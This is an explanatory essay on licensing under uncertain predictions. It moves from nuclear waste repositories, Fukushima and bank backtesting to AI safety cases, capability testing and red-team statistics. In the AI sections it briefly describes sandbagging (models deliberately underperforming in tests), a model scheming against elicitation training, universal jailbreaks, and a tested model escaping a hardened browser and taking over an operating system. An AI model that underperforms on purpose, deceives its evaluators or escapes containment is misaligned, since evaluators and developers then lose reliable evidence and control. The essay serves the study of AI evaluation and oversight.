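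A repository that people can easily reopen is less isolated. Open tunnels need pumps and guards, and a government to pay for them. Filling the tunnels in removes this dependence on people but makes any error much more expensive to correct. How long to wait before filling them in depends on whether the regulator trusts the rock or the institutions more, which a performance assessment cannot settle.

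The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico has the most regular reviews. Since 1999 the Department of Energy has used the site to bury plutonium-contaminated waste from weapons work, about 650 metres down in a bed of salt. The EPA's standard limits the total release of radioactive material over 10,000 years. The chance of exceeding the limit must be below one in 10, and the chance of exceeding ten times the limit must be below one in 1,000. The department must show every five years that the site still complies, and the EPA can suspend or revoke its certification. The EPA first certified the site in 1998 and recertified it in 2006, 2010, 2017 and 2022.

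Analysts update the model's inputs at each recertification. For example, they assume that people will keep drilling in the region at the average rate of the past century, and an oil boom around the site has raised that average. They enter the new rate and check whether the predicted releases still comply. They can't compare a predicted release with a real one, because the model forecasts releases after closure. Recertification therefore helps them find outdated inputs far more easily than a wrong equation.

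### North Anna: the margin was larger than the error

On 23 August 2011 a magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck Virginia, about 18 kilometres from the North Anna nuclear plant. The plant's designers had planned for a peak ground acceleration of 0.12 g on rock, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Instruments at the plant recorded about 0.26 g, more than twice as much.

Both reactors shut down and the plant lost its outside power. Four diesel generators started, but one soon failed because of a coolant leak, and a spare replaced it. The shaking moved 25 of the 27 upright casks of used fuel stored outside by up to 11 centimetres. Each cask weighed more than 100 tonnes. Inspectors found no significant damage to safety equipment, and the NRC let the reactors restart in November.

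The plant's physical margin was the protection that worked. Engineers had made cautious assumptions about the strength of steel and concrete, so the plant could withstand much more than 0.12 g. It was also lucky that the strong shaking lasted only a few seconds. A longer earthquake with the same peak acceleration would have been a harder test, so the case doesn't show that any plant can survive double its design earthquake.

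### Fukushima: one wave, twelve generators

The tsunami that hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011 exceeded every margin the plant had. The plant was originally licensed on the assumption of a 3.1-metre wave. Its owner, TEPCO, raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and to 6.1 metres in 2009. The water reached a height of about 14 to 15 metres at the plant, where reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above the sea.

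The plant had thirteen emergency diesel generators for its six reactors, as well as batteries. If each generator failed independently once in 100 demands, any given twelve would all fail together once in 10²⁴ demands. But the flood disabled twelve within minutes by reaching the generators themselves, their cooling pumps or the electrical panels they fed. It also submerged many of the batteries. A single cause had defeated several layers of protection at once, and three reactor cores melted.

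The thirteenth generator kept reactors 5 and 6 safe because it stood on higher ground and used air for cooling instead of seawater. These differences from the other generators mattered more than the number of generators.

Distance was the only protection left for the people nearby. The authorities evacuated more than 150,000 people, which greatly reduced their exposure, and the wind carried much of the radioactivity out to sea. An emergency plan can work even when every model has failed, but the evacuation was itself dangerous, especially for hospital patients and the elderly. Officials in the prefecture attribute more than 2,000 deaths to the hardships that followed the disaster, with evacuation a major cause.

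TEPCO also had a warning in 2008, when its engineers used a government assessment of offshore earthquakes to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the calculation's assumptions and asked for more study. The company reported the figure to its regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

### WIPP: a drum that nobody expected to burst

Late on 14 February 2014, a drum of waste burst in the salt tunnels at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) and released plutonium and americium. Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had packed it with nitrate salts and a wheat-based cat litter to absorb liquid. Nitrates feed fires and wheat burns, so the mixture slowly heated until it burst the drum. The chemistry was well known, but the site's safety analysis did not cover such a reaction in a drum that had passed the acceptance checks.

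Nobody was underground at the time. An air monitor detected the release and the ventilation switched to filters, which caught most of the radioactivity. A little escaped past dampers that did not close tightly. Tests later found contamination in 22 workers, all at low doses. The site took no more waste for almost three years, and the recovery cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Monitoring and filtration worked even though no one had predicted the cause. The monitor responds to radioactivity in the air, whether the drum has burst, burned or fallen.

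The operational analysis, which covers accidents while people are still filling the repository, failed. The performance assessment covers the 10,000 years after they leave, and it already assumes that the drums will break down and that the salt will close around the waste. One burst drum is therefore little evidence against it, and the EPA recertified the site in 2017. The accident still has some bearing on the performance assessment, because the long-term model depends on records of what the drums contain, and a dangerous mixture went underground despite those records.

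### Banks pay more when their models miss

Bank supervisors can license a large bank to use its own model to decide how much capital to hold against trading losses, on terms that tighten automatically as the model errs. Every day the model estimates the value at risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in 100. The bank then compares this estimate with its actual result, in a check called backtesting. A loss worse than the estimate is called an exception.

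A correct model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, or roughly a year. The Basel Committee, where the main bank supervisors agree common standards, sorts the count into three zones. The bank's capital requirement is based on its model's risk figure times a multiplier, which rises with the number of exceptions.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier, 1996 rules | Multiplier, current Basel standard |
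|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Under the 1996 rules, a bank whose model gives a risk figure of €10 million needs €30 million of capital in the green zone, €36.5 million after seven exceptions and €40 million after ten. The current standard has lower multipliers but is not necessarily more lenient, because it applies them to a different and usually larger figure, the average of the worst 2.5 per cent of losses in a period of market stress. It also tests each trading desk separately, and a desk loses permission to use the model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the one-in-100 level.

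The scale that applies to a bank depends on where it is. Canada and Japan have adopted the current standard. Banks in the United States and the European Union were still under the older multipliers in late 2026. The European Union has postponed the new rules until January 2027, and the United Kingdom plans to apply the new rules on internal models from January 2028.

The zones allow for bad luck. Under the binomial distribution, a model that is exactly right has a 10.8 per cent chance of five or more exceptions in a year, but only about one chance in 4,000 of ten or more. That is why a bank in the yellow zone can argue its case, while the red zone leads almost automatically to the highest multiplier. The test also misses many inaccurate models. If losses exceed the model's figure on two days in 100, twice as often as they should, the bank still has a 44 per cent chance of ending the year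 in the green zone.

The bank must hold more capital even if the supervisor never finds out what is wrong with the model, so it has a reason to look for the cause itself. But the rule counts exceptions and ignores their size, so a loss just over the threshold has the same effect as one ten times larger. It also raises capital requirements when banks are already under strain. When markets fell in early 2020, many banks had a run of exceptions, and the EU let supervisors disregard those that did not result from flaws in the model. That may have been sensible, but it made the penalty less automatic.

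### Will the error show before it is too late to correct?

A regulator can tighten a licence in response to experience only if predictions can be compared with outcomes. A bank's model makes 250 testable predictions a year. A repository that allowed one comparison a year would take 250 years to provide as many, and the early years would reveal little about corrosion that takes millennia.

The doubts about Swedish copper show how an error could appear too late to correct easily. If the first canister goes in around 2035 and begins to leak after 100 years, the leak would start in about 2135. SKB plans to place the last canister around 2090 and then seal the repository, so the error would appear some 45 years after it had become very difficult to correct. In Finland the oldest canisters will be nearly 100 years old at closure, but even there the clay meant to hold back a leak would also hide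 it.

Experiments can provide some of this evidence sooner. SKB buried packages of clay and copper in an underground laboratory near Oskarshamn and dug up two of them in 2019, after about twenty years. The authority found that the results agreed with earlier stages and with conventional understanding of copper corrosion. The experiment would have revealed a process that corrodes through copper in decades, but assessing a slower one would still require extrapolation, which makes the model's error harder to estimate.

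Correcting an error also requires someone who is obliged to act on it. A 2008 calculation revealed TEPCO's error three years before the tsunami, and nothing obliged the company to respond. A new sea wall might have taken longer than three years, but TEPCO could probably have moved some generators and electrical panels uphill in time. In banking, by contrast, a tenth exception raises a bank's capital requirement whatever its managers think of the model. A regulator could write similar triggers into other permits. For example, it could require operators to report any credible calculation above the design basis, and to add protection within a fixed period unless the regulator accepts a rebuttal.

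Protecting the public also requires money, and Finnish power companies have paid into a state fund for nuclear waste since 1988. When Posiva closes the repository, responsibility for the fuel passes to the state. The company has to keep the essential records for the state, because without them a government that discovered a leak in the 23rd century would not know which canisters to dig up.

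## How do AI safety cases use predictions of dangerous capability?

Developers of advanced AI systems also have to base release decisions on predictions. Nobody can observe before release whether one of a system's many users will use it for something like an attack on a power grid. A developer that keeps the system on its own servers can withdraw it if something goes wrong. If the developer publishes the system's files, copies will stay in circulation, and an error in the prediction becomes as hard to correct as an error in a prediction about a sealed repository.

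A safety case sets out the reasons for releasing an AI system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, uses the Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The simplest kind, the inability argument, claims that the system isn't capable of causing a given harm, even without safeguards. In 2024 AISI considered arguments based on capability tests sufficient for some severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because systems at the time lacked the necessary capabilities.

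### From a named harm to a test score

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives a brief sketch of such an argument, in which the developer lists capabilities that would be dangerous and shows that the system lacks them. The first full version came from Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, and deals with cyberattacks. It has five steps:

1. **Name the harm.** The developer claims that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
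2. **List the routes to it.** Each route combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical person with no security expertise uses the system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
3. **Choose tasks that stand in for each route.** The template uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The pass mark is the score of a cybersecurity apprentice.
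4. **Test the system.** It can attempt the tasks alone or with some human oversight, or people can attempt them with its help.
5. **Infer inability.** If the system does not lift the non-expert to the apprentice's level, the developer concludes that it does not open this route.

Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest routes, since a system that can't help with the least sophisticated attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This saves a lot of testing, but it assumes that AI systems find the same things difficult as people do. A system could be good at something that most human attackers can't do.

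Only some of the links in this chain rest on measurements.

| Link | Support in the template | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|
| The listed routes are the ones that matter | Earlier research and outside experts | Judged |
| The tasks resemble the real attack | Expert opinion, sometimes experiments | Mostly judged |
| The pass mark matches an apprentice's skill | Scores of real people, or experts' estimates of them | Measured if somebody runs the experiment |
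| The system scored below the pass mark | Test results and a second review | Measured |
| The testers drew out its full ability | Extra training, known best techniques, independent review | Partly measured |
| Nothing else could explain a low score | None | Assumed |

The fifth link concerns the elicitation gap, the difference between what a system did in testing and what it can do when used with more skill or effort. Testers may not try hard enough, or the system may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Training the system on examples of completed tasks reduces both problems. But a hostile state may have better examples than the testers, such as a private database of software flaws.

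New kinds of attack do not fit the chain, because it is impossible to choose a task to represent an attack that nobody has imagined. For these, the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. Goemans and colleagues list eight "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail. Two concern this part of the argument: harm could spread faster than the developer can respond, and the developer has a strong commercial incentive not to switch off its own product.

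Goemans and colleagues deliberately worded the top claim in terms of "unacceptable" risk without giving a number, because linking test scores to a numerical limit would suggest a rigour the field does not yet have.

Developers often use shorter arguments. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes comparing a new system with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new system is weaker in every respect, that is usually enough to judge it safe too. The comparison can't show that a developer's most capable system is safe, because there is no stronger one already judged safe. For that system, the developer can test whether some obstacle to misuse remains, such as the laboratory skills a novice would need to make a biological weapon. It can also have novices act out much of the attack in a safe simulation, with and without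 the system's help.

### How much will capability grow before the next test?

A test result describes a system on the day of the test. Users later find better prompts and connect the system to new tools, and the developer trains a successor.

In an invented example, apprentices score 50 on a set of tasks, which is the pass mark, and the system scores 30. The developer plans to test again in six months. If the system's score has been rising by 3 points a month, the forecast is 48, just under the pass mark, but at 4 points a month it is 54. The developer therefore needs a forecast as well as a score to make the inability argument, unless it tests so often that growth between tests hardly matters. Goemans and colleagues suggest a cautious pass mark to leave room for some improvement after release.

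A safety margin based on past growth in capabilities fails if that growth speeds up. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this as a limitation of its own argument, because relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

### How much harm would the capability cause?

A developer also has to predict what people would do with the capability. A system that makes an attack easier adds little risk if hardly anyone attempts the attack, or if attackers give up before they get past the safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at AISI and elsewhere, includes a risk model for this. The system it considers has already shown a dangerous capability, which rules out an inability argument, so the paper argues that safeguards keep the risk below a chosen limit.

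The annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D the damage from a successful one, p(t) the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to persist. The analyst calculates R once for a world without the AI system and once for a world with the protected system. The difference is the "uplift", the risk that the system adds. (The paper's printed formula for the first case uses the success curve of the unprotected system, apparently by mistake.)

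The safeguard test results affect the risk model through p(t). A red team, people paid to get around the safeguards, records how long it takes to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The risk model adds that time to the time an attacker would have needed anyway. If work that takes 30 days with an unprotected system takes 90 days with a protected one, the attacker's chance of success after 90 days with the protected system is the same as after 30 days with the unprotected one.

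Suppose novices make 20 attempts a year at an attack that would cause $1 billion in damage, and give up after 90 days if they haven't succeeded. Without AI, 1 per cent of attempts succeed, so the expected damage is $200 million a year. With an unprotected AI system, 5 per cent succeed and the expected damage is $1 billion. With safeguards, novices make only 30 days' worth of progress in 90 days, so 1.5 per cent succeed and the expected damage is $300 million. Compared with no AI, the protected system adds $100 million a year in expected damage, and the unprotected one would add $800 million.

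If the limit is $150 million, the developer can release the protected system. But the red team measured only the delay, and experts estimated the other inputs. If there are really 40 attempts a year, the uplift doubles to $200 million and the system exceeds the limit, even though the safeguards haven't changed.

Clymer and colleagues state six assumptions and acknowledge that some are false, though they think the analyst can make each one cautious. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed. A helpful system might lead people to try who otherwise wouldn't. An analyst can account for this by raising the assumed number of attempts, but there is little evidence on how far to raise it.

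The developer also has to predict how long the safeguards will last. In the example safety case, the red team keeps working after release and the developer promises to correct any problem within a month. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets any request past the safeguards. In the simulation, the risk took three months to cross the limit because attackers needed time to finish their work. That figure depends on the inputs chosen for what the paper calls a "toy model". The approach doesn't work for an attack that takes a few days or a handful of requests, because the harm would come before the correction.

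AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the risk model as a way to set pass marks for safeguard tests, which may be the model's best use. A developer can see how much delay it would need under several guesses about the number of attackers, without having to accept any one guess.

### How confidence shrinks along the chain

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and leave assigning probabilities to later work. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to assign them using Assurance 2.0, a three-stage method developed by the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby. The developer first builds an argument in which every step is logically valid and the evidence is strong enough to accept. Critics then search for defeaters, and the developer must answer each one or change the system or the argument.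 Finally, someone has to decide whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

Barrett and colleagues applied this to the part of the cyber template about new kinds of attack. In their expanded version, the developer claims that it could detect such an attack and take the system offline within seven days. This depends on three claims: that it could notice the attack within one day, revise the safety case in five and switch the system off in one. They gave these claims illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.43. The argument also needs four linking assumptions, for instance that a rehearsal of the shutdown was realistic, and doubts about those lower the result to 0.2. A more cautious method, which subtracts the sum of all the doubts from 1, gives zero. For either method to give 95 per cent confidence, each of the seven components would need a probability of about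 99.3 per cent, and these components are only a small fragment of a full safety case.

The same arithmetic applies to the main chain. Suppose a reviewer gives these probabilities:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| The list of routes is complete | 0.90 |
| The tasks represent the routes | 0.90 |
| The pass mark is right | 0.95 |
| The testers drew out the full ability | 0.85 |
| The score is correct | 0.99 |

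The chance that all five premises hold is 0.65 if they are independent, even though the measured score is almost certain. The chance falls to 0.59 if no two premises can fail together. It is at most 0.85, when the other premises fail only in cases where the testers also missed some ability.

The probability that the system is dangerous may be lower than 35 per cent, because the system could be safe even if the argument fails. For example, the list of routes may be incomplete, but the system may be useless for the missing route too. The chance of harm if the argument fails needs a separate estimate, as in the formula of Ord and colleagues.

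### Why the numbers proved hard to justify

The argument depends on probabilities that someone has to supply. One of them in the example is the chance that executives would take a profitable system offline within a day, which is a forecast of how people will behave under pressure. Another is the chance of detecting a kind of attack that nobody has seen before. Assurance 2.0 does not specify how to obtain these probabilities or how high they must be.

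The method for combining them assumes that the claims are independent, but the same team and budget may be responsible for monitoring, revision and shutdown. It also penalises thoroughness because each extra claim adds doubt, so a developer who spells out ten assumptions gets a lower total than one who mentions three. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say the absolute values have little significance and recommend using them for comparisons. In interviews cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 of 19 safety case practitioners had a negative view of numerical confidence methods and one had a positive view.

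Barrett and colleagues tried to make the inputs at least reproducible. They had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, act as a panel of simulated experts and revise their estimates over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the forecasting site Metaculus. The panel then estimated the chance that each of the eight defeaters in the cyber template would hold. Its estimates for seven of them were between 62 and 73 per cent. It gave a 19 per cent chance to the eighth, that a system would scheme successfully against the extra training meant to reveal its abilities.

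Ten repetitions gave similar results, but copies of one language model probably share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right. The forecasting test is also weak evidence, since most of its questions were unrelated to AI safety arguments. The list of doubts is probably more useful than the figures. A developer who learns that the shutdown promise is the weakest part of the argument can rehearse the shutdown more realistically, whether the promise's probability is 0.6 or 0.8.

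### When a developer "cannot rule out" a capability

As AI systems improve, they start to pass the tests that inability arguments rely on. The developer may then be unable to rule out that a system has crossed a danger threshold, even though it hasn't shown that the system has crossed it. Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4.

The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged its previous system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the stand-in tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Anthropic released Opus 4 without determining whether it crossed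 the threshold. It applied a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, because it "could not rule out the need" for them.

The protections included separate AI systems that screen questions and answers for dangerous biological content, and more than 100 security controls against theft of Opus 4's files. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan says the company was not claiming to know that Opus 4 was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Anthropic could remove the protections if further study ruled out the risk.

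OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra on 7 August 2026. The decision concerned the company's highest cyber threshold, Critical. A system meets this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out this level of capability.

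OpenAI restricted work on Astra before the model's classification was settled. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses in which the system acted on its own. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still cited only "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold.

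By 1 September OpenAI had resolved this doubt, and *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the system meets the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because it might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown ones. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. The precaution of 7 August was therefore justified, and waiting for proof would have meant working on the system under the weaker controls for more than three weeks.

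Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the summary of Google's safety assessment "cannot rule out various thresholds".

### Who has to remove the doubt?

If a developer treats a system as safe until a test shows a dangerous capability, an inconclusive test favours release without extra protection. Anthropic's policy in 2025 had the opposite default. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the stricter standard applied if a system had reached a threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that it was sufficiently far below. Suppose the threshold is 50 and testers can say only that a system's true level is between 40 and 55. The system counts as below the threshold under the first default and above it under Anthropic's.

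The reversal resembles the Waddenzee test, under which reasonable doubt counts against the project. Goemans and colleagues warn that testers under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the system does badly. Reversing the default makes this less useful, at least if reviewers insist on good evidence before they accept that a system is far below the threshold.

But doubt about a protected habitat leads to refusal, whereas at Anthropic it led to release with more safeguards. The developer then has to predict that the safeguards will work. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 per cent for an earlier system, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Estimating risk from a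 refusal rate therefore requires accounting for the other protections and estimating how long attackers would persist, as the AISI model does. OpenAI also used automatic screening and limits on who could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, among other protections, and judged that together its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

Mistaken doubt about a model's safety burdens the developer and its users. Anthropic expected its filters to block some harmless requests, and OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate security work. Clymer and colleagues worry that very cautious tests will "cry wolf" and burden companies for no benefit. This concern is fair if the protections are expensive and hard to remove, but weaker if they are temporary and the developer does the further testing needed to lift them.

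The developers also wrote these rules and judged their own compliance, even if the law imposes further duties. "Sufficiently far below" has no numerical definition, so a company under pressure could accept a smaller margin.

Developers still make inability arguments, because a system that might have crossed one threshold may still be below the next. When Anthropic put Opus 4 under ASL-3, it also had to determine that the system did not need the stricter ASL-4. Two months earlier, the company had added a threshold for systems that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

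More recent safety arguments combine inability with other claims. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has added safety cases to its process and requires a safety review before a system moves from research to internal use, and again before it is released to the public. The main argument about misaligned AI in Anthropic's August 2026 report has eight claims. The first is a limited form of inability, that the systems are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Others concern how the systems tend to behave and whether protections would stop them. The seventh is that the company has considered enough of the ways harm could happen, which no test score can establish.

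## How tightly can tests and forecasts bound an AI system's dangerous capabilities?

An argument that an AI system lacks a dangerous capability can go wrong in four ways. The test may be too small to catch a rare success (sampling error). The testers may fail to draw out everything the system can do (an elicitation gap). People may get more or less out of the system in real use than the test suggested. And the system, or its successor, may improve faster than the developer forecast. Researchers now have some measurements of each error, but some can rule out much more than others.

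### No success in 3,000 trials

Evaluators mostly look for a capability and report it if they find it. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, set out what it takes to support the opposite claim. The tester starts by assuming that the system succeeds at some threshold rate p₀ or more, runs n independent trials and counts k successes. The tester may reject the assumption only if k or fewer successes would be improbable at that rate, for example if

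P(k or fewer successes in n trials, at rate p₀) < 0.05

If an AI system never succeeds at a dangerous task in 3,000 trials, its true success rate is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the same bound as for reactor software that passes 3,000 tests without a failure. One success would raise that limit to about 0.16 per cent.

A success rate just under 0.1 per cent still allows about ten successes in 10,000 attempts, and users of a popular system may make far more attempts. Whether ten successes matter depends on the harm. Ten convincing scam emails would make little difference, but ten working plans to attack a power grid might.

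A test can also be too small to reliably clear a system whose true success rate is below the threshold. If the true rate is 0.02 per cent, a fifth of the threshold, the chance of seeing no success in 3,000 trials is only 55 per cent, so the tester would fail to clear the system almost half the time. Such a test has low statistical power. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied.

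Testing for several capabilities requires more clean trials for each one. If a system had ten dangerous capabilities, each exactly at the threshold rate, ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level would have a 40 per cent chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent among the ten tests, so each needs about 5,300 clean trials. In Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's sequential version, the tester weighs the evidence after every trial and stops once it is strong enough either way. This takes up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

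All of this assumes that the trials are independent, but many evaluations repeat the same tasks. For example, 3,000 trials might consist of 100 attempts at each of 30 tasks. If the system can carry out 5 per cent of the attacks that the tasks are meant to represent, there is a 21 per cent chance that the 30 tasks include none of those attacks. If every attempt fails, the tester can conclude that the system can carry out less than about 10 per cent of such attacks, but not that it can carry out less than 0.1 per cent. The repeated attempts make the tester more certain about those 30 tasks but add little information about others.

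### How much is a clean result worth?

A regulator cannot tell from a confidence limit how far to change its mind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the hypothesis that a system produces harmful output at some rate with the hypothesis that it does so half as often. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a clean result on all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. A regulator who initially gave the higher rate a 50 per cent probability should lower that to about 44 per cent.

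For common harms the same test is quite informative. At a harm rate of 1 per cent, 138 prompts without a failure halve the odds of the worse hypothesis, and 458 cut them to a tenth. Kaur, of the research lab at the security company APIsec, argues from this that critics are wrong to dismiss safety benchmarks altogether. But even 100,000 such prompts cannot halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, and the catastrophic harms that regulators worry about most may be that rare.

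Skilled testers can provide more evidence than a longer list of prompts. Suppose, using Kaur's illustrative percentages, that a red team would break an unsafe system 90 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent of the time. If the team fails to break a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold. The same reduction would take about 4,400 prompts from a fixed benchmark at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team breaks safe and unsafe systems equally often, its failure provides no evidence about which kind it tested. Measuring the real percentages would require a collection of systems already known to be safe or unsafe, and no such collection is likely to exist for the most dangerous capabilities.

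### Forecasting answers too rare to see in testing

AI systems usually choose their words partly at random, so a question that gets a refusal on the first try may get a harmful answer on the thousandth. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small, openly available systems on 313 harmful questions, without any tricks to get around their safety training. It compared a single answer to each question with 10,000 answers.

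| System | Questions with a harmful answer, one try | Questions with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These results are about willingness to answer more than ability, but a developer needs to bound both if its safety case relies on refusals.

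Testing every question 10,000 times is impractical. Angell and colleagues therefore make an unsafe copy of the system by adjusting its internal activity, sample answers from the copy, and correct for the difference. In a simplified example, the real system gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives it once in 10, so each harmful answer from the copy counts as a thousandth of an answer. In 500 tries, the copy gives about 50 harmful answers, which together count as 0.05. Dividing 0.05 by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. Sampling the real system 500 times would probably have produced no harmful answers. The method needs full access to the system's internals, so an outside evaluator can use it only with the developer's help.

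In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how likely a model is to answer harmfully to the worst question users would ask, using a much smaller set of test questions. For each test question, they measure the probability p of a harmful answer, which can be tiny without being zero. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against how rare each one is. The points often lie close to a straight line, and the researchers extend this line to rarer questions.

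Suppose the worst question in 100 has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4, and if the line stays straight, it halves again with every tenfold increase in questions. The worst question in 10,000 then has a 1 in 100 chance, and the worst in 100,000 has a 1 in 10 chance. A developer who tested 1,000 questions would probably have seen no harmful answers, but would still have reason to expect some after release.

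Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested forecasts using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 per cent were. About a third of the forecasts were too low and so understated the danger. This accuracy is useful for deciding where to investigate further, but poor for judging whether a system meets an acceptance criterion if a tenfold error could put it over the limit. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that users ask the same sort of questions as the testers and do not adapt to the system's refusals.

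Later tests were less encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would open with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven systems they tried. In one case, which they picked because the error was large, their forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

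They say this happens partly because the line can curve, and partly because a small test may lack a rare kind of prompt that users will eventually send. If one prompt in a hundred million gets past the safeguards, a million test prompts will probably include none, while ten billion user prompts will include about a hundred. When the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones, no method of extrapolating from the common ones will help. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the system itself so that its failures are easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three. They concede that training against a risk score may also make the score a worse measure of safety.

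Angell and colleagues also report accurate forecasts, but from an easier test. They split 7,725 reworded questions at random, using 30 per cent for evaluation and 70 per cent to represent deployment, so they had to extrapolate to a set only a little over twice as large. Their findings on rewording are worrying enough to outweigh the reassurance from the forecasts. Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 28 per cent chance after another AI system rephrased it, even though the rephrasing was not meant to get round the safeguards.

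### How much ability do testers miss?

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI limits each system to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that such systems read and write) per task so that it can compare results over time. AISI acknowledges that this limit creates an elicitation gap, meaning that the results understate what the systems can do.

One of AISI's test suites includes six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Without the cap, which an attacker would have no reason to observe, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. In a separate exercise, where systems attack a simulated company network, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. AISI also uses simple software around the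 system and expects better tools to raise the scores further.

Testers can narrow the gap between a system's measured and actual capabilities by spending more, but they can't calculate how much of it remains. If scores stop rising as the budget grows, that is some evidence that the testers are near the limit of their current tools, though someone may soon build better ones. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical paper, therefore treats the highest level of danger an evaluation reveals as a lower bound on how dangerous the system is. It models the chance that a test misses a system above a threshold as a "test sensitivity", but someone has to know that sensitivity before the model can produce a number.

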